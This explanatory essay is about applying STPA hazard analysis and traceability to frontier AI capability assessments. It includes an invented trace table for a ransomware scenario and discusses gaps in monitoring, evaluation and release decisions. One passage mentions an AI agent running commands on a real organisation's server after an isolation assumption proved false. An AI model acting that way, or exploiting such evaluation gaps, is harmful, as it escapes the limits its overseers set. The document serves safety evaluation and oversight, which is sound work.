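| System and analysts | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Engine control, Rolls-Royce | the standard process, including independent reviews and two years of flight tests | 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, and several late design changes |
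| Flight navigation software, Beihang University | fault trees and FMEA | gaps in the older analyses, which had failed to prevent 20 serious events |
| Rotary-wing aircraft, MIT and the University of Alabama | the US military's standard assessment | additional hazards, and some known ones that assessors had rated too low |
| Smoke control in an aircraft, Embraer | standard methods, used in parallel | further accidents caused by interactions, and hidden assumptions about people |
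| Online services, Google | past incidents | defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents |

The engine case is the most persuasive because later events confirmed the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the Rolls-Royce team published its findings in 2014. Engineers used the standard process to develop control systems with the same purpose for other aircraft, and the FAA approved them without an STPA. On two later flights, such a system shut down both engines as the analysis had predicted, though nobody died. The changes made after the second event matched those the STPA team had proposed years earlier.

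Google's pilot took little effort. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, or about five person-months if each gave it half their time. But it concerned the reliability of online services rather than safety, and the figure of four incidents rests on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The pilot also didn't test whether another method would have found the same defects.

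These cases don't show whether STPA is better than the alternatives. Most of the teams examined systems that others had already analysed, and analysts often find something new on a second look, whatever method they use. A team using fault trees for the same number of hours might also have found some of the 30 engine problems. The summaries also don't include the number of false leads. Thomas and Van Houdt selected their 60 cases from what they describe as thousands. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook, the FAA evaluation and the published account of Google's pilot.

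A fairer trial would give several teams the same design, containing flaws known only to the organisers. The organisers would randomly assign each team a method, allow equal time, and count the flaws found and the false alarms. Such a trial would be expensive and hard to staff.

Aviation's standards writers have treated STPA as an addition to established methods. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents AIR6913, a document for companies that use the established guidelines ARP4761 and ARP4754. It describes STPA as a "supplemental lens" to use alongside them. This seems reasonable, because the evidence for adding STPA is much stronger than the evidence for dropping the other methods.

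### Criticisms and replies

STPA's results depend heavily on the analysts. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, an STPA team has limited success without a facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large projects. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026), a workshop talk, describes a government-funded project that fell short after several years of work, although its engineers were talented and highly educated. An audit began partly because an influential insider happened to know STPA. The auditors used a worksheet based on SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that sets out the steps of an STPA and the documents it should produce.

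Supporters can reply that every hazard analysis depends on competent people, and that a standard makes poor work easier to spot. Thomas and Van Houdt also report that other teams with ordinary STPA training consistently found the engine control system's flaws when they analysed it. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot study in a few weeks. That may be true, but an AI company that relied on a few weeks' training for its release decisions would be ignoring the advice on facilitators.

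STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas regard this as a strength, because they have seen teams dismiss realistic hazards as too unlikely to matter. In their example of lithium-ion batteries in an aircraft, the manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius adds that the worst AI risks have too few precedents, if any, to calculate a rate.

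But a board with limited time has to choose what to fix first. Leveson and Thomas would rank the findings by the losses they lead to, which doesn't help when all four unsafe actions lead to L-1. Analysts could use other evidence, such as how often a board has approved a model before its tests were finished. Numerical estimates, like those Murray and colleagues made for cyberattacks, could also complement an STPA, as long as nobody uses a low estimate to delete a scenario from the list.

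Analysts also lack a clear rule for when to stop. The four headings may be complete, but the contexts that analysts write under them are not, and several of the handbook's lists of causes end in "etc.". Suppose the board approved a dangerous model because the tests were too short. The tests were short because computing time was scarce, and it was scarce because the company had promised it to a product team. Analysts could keep tracing causes like this for a long time, so Leveson's criticism of the Cali investigation partly applies to her own method. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should make omissions within the structure easier to see, but it can't reveal a controller that nobody included. A practical rule would be to stop at a cause that a named person in the company has the power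 to change.

Finally, an STPA can produce more material than anyone will read. A company with ten controllers and five actions each would have 50 actions and 200 boxes. One unsafe action per box and three scenarios for each would make 600 scenarios. Mylius replies that a team can choose the loss that worries it most and examine only the unsafe actions that lead to it. The team can also reuse much of the control structure for the next model. He suggests that language models could do some of the work, because STPA divides it into small tasks with recorded links. He also cites a 2025 paper by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using language models to write safety arguments should be treated as experimental until research shows that it works.

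### STPA for AI

Mylius found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks describe looking for hazards through expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but mention no systematic method. He argues that without one, nobody can be very confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. Some companies may be more systematic in private than their frameworks show. He recommends that companies state their method in their frameworks so that outsiders can judge it.

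Researchers had suggested STPA for AI before Mylius extended it to the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius cites Dobbe (2022) and a review by Koessler and Schuett (2023) as making the case for it, and Khlaaf proposed it for studying behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used case studies of narrow AI systems to show how unsafe control actions could lead to losses. Ayvali (2025) described how to apply the method to the wider process of developing AI. Mylius doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed what he found.

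He applies STPA to the system around a model and leaves the model's internal workings to other researchers. That system includes input filters, identity checks, monitoring, incident response and the people who run them. These parts might each work well alone but badly together. For example, a filter might block an account's suspicious requests before the monitoring team sees them, so the team never learns that the same person is trying again from other accounts.

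Capability evaluations would inform a controller's process model in an STPA, such as the release board's beliefs about what a model can do. Where safety depends on the model being unable to do something, the STPA would in turn set requirements for evaluations, such as a minimum time for each attempt. Mylius also shows how to build a safety case from the same links. The case would argue that the system is safe because the developer has prevented each loss by preventing the hazards behind it, and so on down to evidence about particular safeguards.

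AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using other software, fit STPA in one respect, because Mylius allows an agent to be a controller, just like a person or a team. In the simulated hospital network, one of the agent's control actions would be "run a command on a server". Under "provided", the analysts would write that the agent runs the command on a real organisation's server. That entry would have pointed them to the assumption about isolation that proved false in the summer of 2026.

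The difficulty is in the second step, where analysts list the actions each controller can take. This is easy for the release board, which can approve, refuse, delay or withdraw a release. But an agent that writes its own programs may find a way to act that its designers did not anticipate, and the four headings apply only to actions on the list. Analysts can use a broad entry such as "send data outside the network", but then most of the work is thinking of ways the agent might do so. STPA is therefore likely to reveal more about the people and procedures around a general-purpose model than about what the model itself might do.

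Mylius recommends that companies without a structured method run a pilot. One or two people would take a single harm scenario, interview those who know the system, list the unsafe actions and loss scenarios, compare them with the hazards the company already knew about, and record how long the work took. A company could improve on this by giving a second pair of people the same scenario and amount of time but a different method, so that a second look alone could not explain any extra findings.

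## What would a fully traced AI capability assessment look like?

An assessment is fully traced when a reader can start from any loss, task or decision and find everything connected to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends something close to this in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its report on current practice. The report advises evaluators to connect their test results to specific threat models and explain how the evidence supports their conclusions about risk.

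The invented example below does this for the criminal who uses an AI model to take over a small firm's network, starting from one infected office computer. It contains three deliberate faults.

### A trace table for one break-in

The loss, L1, is that the firm loses its files or pays a ransom to get them back. The evaluators divide the attack into five steps and claim, for each one, that the model cannot carry it out for an untrained criminal. They give version 1.0 of the model 20 attempts at each of tasks 1 to 10. If it succeeds more often than the threshold allows, the claim fails. For steps where experts expect an untrained criminal to get stuck, the developer then follows decision D2, which is to hold the release and test the whole attack from start to finish. For the other steps it follows D1 and stops counting the step as an obstacle to the criminal.

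In the elicitation column, "commands" means the model can run commands, "security software" means it also has standard security-testing programs, and the figures are token budgets per attempt.

| Loss | Scenario step | Claim: the model cannot… | Task | Elicitation used | Threshold | Result | Assumption | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 Explore | C1: map the network | 1: map 5 computers | commands, 10m | 10 | 20 | real networks respond alike | D1 |
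| L1 | 1 Explore | C1: map the network | 2: map 50 computers | commands, 10m | 10 | 17 | real networks respond alike | D1 |
| L1 | 2 Gain rights | C2: get an administrator's password | 3: search shared folders | commands, 10m | 3 | 2 | real folders are no untidier | D2 |
| L1 | 2 Gain rights | C2: get an administrator's password | 4: exploit outdated software | security software, 100m | 3 | 1 | real software is no older | D2 |
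| L1 | 2 Gain rights | C2: get an administrator's password | 5: persuade a simulated help desk | chat only | 3 | 3 | real staff are as wary | D2 |
| L1 | 3 Move | C3: reach the file server | 6: network without alerts | security software, 100m | 3 | 2 | few firms are easier to attack | D2 |
| L1 | 3 Move | C3: reach the file server | 7: network with alerts | security software, 100m | 3 | 0 | someone reads the alerts | D2 |
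| L1 | 3 Move | C3: reach the file server | 8: volunteer directs the model | commands, 10m | 3 | 1 | volunteers try as hard as criminals | D2 |
| L1 | 4 Destroy backups | C4: delete the backups | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| L1 | 5 Extort | C5: lock the files and get paid | 9: lock a practice server's files | commands, 10m | 10 | not yet run | real servers are similar | none |
| L1 | 5 Extort | C5: lock the files and get paid | 10: negotiate with a simulated owner | chat only | 10 | 6 | real owners pay as readily | D1 |
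| none | none | none | 11: 500 public programming exercises | chat only | none | 405 of 500 | none | none |
| none | none | none | 12: ask volunteer clerks to pay a fake invoice | chat only | none | 14 of 20 | real clerks are as wary | none |

### Finding the gaps

A reviewer reading forwards starts at L1 and moves right along each step. The path for step 4 stops at the claim, because no task tests whether the model can delete the firm's backups. A firm with intact backups can restore its files and refuse to pay, so this step may be what protects most firms. The evaluators need to add task 13, a practice network with a backup server. They also have to decide whether the criminal can reach the backups, since some firms keep a copy disconnected from the network. Until they run task 13, they shouldn't count step 4 as an obstacle.

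The path for task 9 ends at a threshold of 10 successes, and nobody has recorded what happens above it. Managers who want to release the model could dismiss 15 successes as harmless, or quote 2 successes as evidence of safety. Because task 9 hasn't run yet, the evaluators can still enter D1, with the date and the name of the person who approved it.

The reviewer can also find this gap by working backward from each decision to the thresholds that lead to it. Tasks 1, 2 and 10 lead to D1 and tasks 3 to 8 lead to D2, which accounts for every threshold except task 9's. NASA advises keeping the matrix in a sortable form, which makes such checks quick.

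To read the trace backwards, the reviewer starts at each task and looks left for the step it serves. Tasks 11 and 12 have none. If nobody can name a decision that the programming score from task 11 would change, the evaluators should drop the task, since it makes the assessment look more thorough than it is. Alternatively, they could keep it for the "relative capability assessments" that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which developers use general benchmarks to compare a new model with earlier ones and judge how much further testing it needs. Task 11 would then get its own row, with a threshold and a decision.

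Task 12 is more worrying, because 14 of the 20 clerks agreed to pay. The criminal could take the firm's money by email without breaking into anything. The evaluators should add a loss, "the firm pays a fraudulent bill", and a scenario that leads to it. But they have already seen the score, so any threshold they choose now will be suspect. Someone who hasn't seen it should set the threshold, and the team should then run the task again with new clerks.

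### When something changes

Engineers call a link suspect when an item at either end has changed since anyone last checked it. The table shows how this works for three changes that could happen after the evaluators have repaired the faults.

| Change | Suspect links | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0 | every task to its result | 3 to 8 and 10 again; 9 and 13 for the first time |
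| Customers may use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million | tasks 1, 2, 3 and 8 to their results | 3 and 8 again; 9 with the larger budget |
| Criminals start buying stolen administrators' passwords | step 2 to L1; claim C3 to tasks 6, 7 and 8 | 6, 7 and 8, rebuilt so that the model starts with a password |

Tasks 1 and 2 don't need another run after the first two changes, because the model is already over their thresholds and a better model or a larger budget probably wouldn't change that. The larger budget doesn't affect tasks 4, 6 and 7, which already had 100 million tokens, or the short conversations in tasks 5 and 10.

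The test results are all still true now that criminals can buy passwords. Version 1.0 failed to find a password in 18 of its 20 searches, but a criminal no longer needs it to find one. A tool that watches for new version numbers would miss this, because nothing in the laboratory has changed. The owner of the scenario has to follow what criminals are doing and flag the affected links.

Evidence from real use can have the same effect, as it can for cars already on the road. Suppose the AI developer's monitoring catches a criminal who reached a file server with the model's help. Claim C3 is then false, whatever the scores on its three tasks, and the evaluators need to find out how their networks differed from the real one.

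### Keeping pace with releases

Once regulators have approved an aircraft's software, manufacturers have a strong reason to leave it alone. Rempel's doctoral thesis, *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (2016), describes what engineers call the "Big Freeze", in which the cost of assessment and certification makes it hard to change a certified product. Rempel built a prototype tool that can recheck a project's traceability links whenever somebody changes an item.

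AI developers change their products far more often, and new models came out while the laboratory trial with novices was running. In the break-in example, version 1.1 needs 180 attempts for one scenario, 20 for each of nine tasks. Most of them can run unattended, but task 8 needs volunteers. A team with a week before release will be tempted to reuse the old result for that task, though the version numbers in the table would show that it had done so.

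Relative assessments could save some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum considers it reasonable to treat a new model as safe if it is broadly less capable than one that developers have already judged safe without safeguards. That helps with smaller models, but a developer's most capable model has no stronger earlier model for comparison. The Forum also warns that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model's ordinary benchmark scores are lower than the earlier model's.

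### Do trace links help?

The best evidence on trace links comes from a controlled experiment in Mäder and Egyed's *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). In it, 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they were on average 24 per cent faster and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions.

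An earlier paper, Mäder and Egyed's *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance* (2012), reported an experiment of the same design with 52 people, who were 21 per cent faster and produced 60 per cent more correct solutions with traceability. The later paper looks like an extension of this one, so the two probably don't confirm each other independently.

The experiment measured how well people change software that somebody else wrote. The closest equivalent for AI is an evaluator who takes over from a colleague and has to work out which tasks depend on a scenario that has changed. Links would plausibly help that evaluator too. But the experiment didn't test whether links reveal missing hazards or prevent accidents, which are the main reasons for using them in safety work.

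*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) also describes a follow-up study of medium and large open-source projects. Mäder and Rempel measured how well the existing links supported work on each component and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder concludes that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate, but the comparison alone can't establish that, since careful developers may both record more links and make fewer mistakes.

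Most of the other research is weaker. *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution* (2021) reviewed 63 papers from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 36 relied on toy examples or demonstrations, ten on industrial studies and two on established industrial practice. Practitioners co-wrote three of the papers and wrote none alone. The most commonly reported benefit, in 38 papers, was help working out what a change would affect. This matches the use in the break-in example, but in many of the papers researchers were promoting a method they had designed themselves.

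### What the links cost

Adding traceability links to a finished system can take a prohibitive amount of work. RE Magazine, a publication for requirements engineers, gives the example of a public medical insurance system with 2.7 million lines of code. At an estimated two hours per method, linking each of its 45,262 methods (small units of code) to a requirement would take 90,524 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

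AI evaluators have far fewer items to link. The break-in table has about forty links, excluding the assumptions. At two hours each, one person could record and justify them in two weeks. Fifty scenarios of that size would take about 4,000 hours, or more than two years of one person's time, which a large developer could staff.

Upkeep is the harder part. In the review of 63 papers, 22 named the effort of creating and maintaining links as a drawback. NASA recommends giving the job to a named member of the team because it is so laborious. When nobody maintains the links, they decay. Rempel reports that an analysis of submissions to the US regulator of medical devices found serious deficiencies in almost all of them, including missing links, redundant links and links too coarse for readers to see the reasons behind them. All of these companies were trying to satisfy the regulator's guidelines.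 Most AI developers have no such regulator, so they are unlikely to do better without help.

*Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) describes tools that can do part of the work by comparing the wording of two documents and suggesting missing links. But in many safety-critical fields, a tool must find almost every true link. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a task is a fair test of a claim. A tool might well link task 6 to C3 because both mention a network, but it couldn't judge whether few firms are easier to attack.

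The size of the matrix is also a problem. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), Goodrum, Metoyer and Cleland-Huang note that the matrix is the most common way to record links but becomes harder to use as a system grows. The break-in table has 117 cells, and fifty scenarios would need nearly 6,000. Reviewers would have to use software to find gaps, then read only the rows it flagged.

### When a complete table misleads

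There is good evidence that all this can turn into paperwork. Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022), in *When Traceability Goes Awry*, report on a large telecommunications company whose testing effort didn't match the quality of its products in use. They called the mismatch "quality inflation". Managers suspected that staff were deliberately writing tests that would pass.

To find where this was happening, the researchers had to connect requirements to tests, but the company kept no direct links between them. They tried using defect reports instead, but only about a tenth named the code change that fixed the defect. Developers also had to fill in a template with each code change, which included a field for the defect. The researchers read 50 of these entries and found that automatic tools had filled in most of them, or that people had used the field for another purpose. Many fields in the requirements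 tracking system were blank or contained boilerplate.

The same could happen to the break-in table. Somebody could fill every gap in a few minutes by typing "step 3" beside task 11, "step 5" beside task 12 and "D1" beside task 9, and by linking task 6 to step 4 on the grounds that file servers and backup servers are both servers. The filled table would be worse than the version with three faults, because a reviewer could no longer find the faults. A company that judges its evaluators by how complete their tables are will encourage this.

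AI evaluators can't always write a missing test, so their managers should accept an entry of "none" if it comes with a reason. A reviewer could also choose five links at random and try to show that each is wrong. This would take a few hours and catch the false link between task 6 and step 4, which a search for empty cells would miss. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and reviewers need the same independence.

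Fucci and colleagues suggest that researchers may have overstated the need for traceability. The telecommunications company they studied had thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, and it kept its customers satisfied through workarounds and the way it organised its teams. They still think links between requirements and tests are important, but advise companies to be selective about other links.

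Their advice is sensible, but the company's success is weak evidence that AI evaluators can do without trace links. Telecom customers report faults, which the company can then repair. If a claim that a model can't help criminals is wrong, the developer may not find out until after an attack. AI evaluators could be selective by keeping full traces only for the scenarios with the worst losses.

### Publishing a trace without the sensitive parts

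Some cells in a trace could help an attacker. A task description might reveal a method, and a prompt that drew out a dangerous skill would do so again. Publishing tasks also spoils them, because later models may train on the answers. Developers could publish the rest:

| Column | Public version | Only for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, threshold, result, decision | in full | nothing |
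| Scenario step and claim | in general terms | details that would help an attacker |
| Task | type, number and version | content and answers |
| Elicitation | tools, budget and amount of further training | prompts and training data |
| Assumption | in full where harmless | weaknesses in named products or organisations |

For biological weapons, even the list of steps may be too sensitive to publish, and the public version might have to identify the steps only by number. It should still include every row and distinguish steps whose tasks are "withheld" from steps with "none". Readers could then count the steps that have no tasks without knowing what the steps are.

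Before running the tasks, the developer could also publish a hash of the full plan, including its thresholds and decisions. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An auditor who later received the plan could confirm that nobody had changed a threshold after seeing the results.

The public and restricted versions should come from a single record. Fucci and colleagues found that the telecommunications company kept its detailed requirements in a system it had built itself, partly because they contained commercial secrets. That system had no ready-made connection to the others, which was one reason for the missing links. An AI developer that keeps its scenarios in a restricted system and its tasks in another could create the same problem.

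Someone outside the company has to check the withheld cells. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They consider it unresolved who should do the audits and how to share the results. A government body such as AISI is a plausible choice for cyber and biological scenarios, because it already tests models and would be better able than a private auditor to compare a scenario with secret intelligence about attackers.

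The auditor could open a sample of the withheld cells, compare version numbers and repeat a few tasks, but these checks would not reveal a scenario that the developer had left out. The auditor should therefore write its own list of scenarios before opening the developer's table, because people who have read someone else's list tend to come up with similar ideas.
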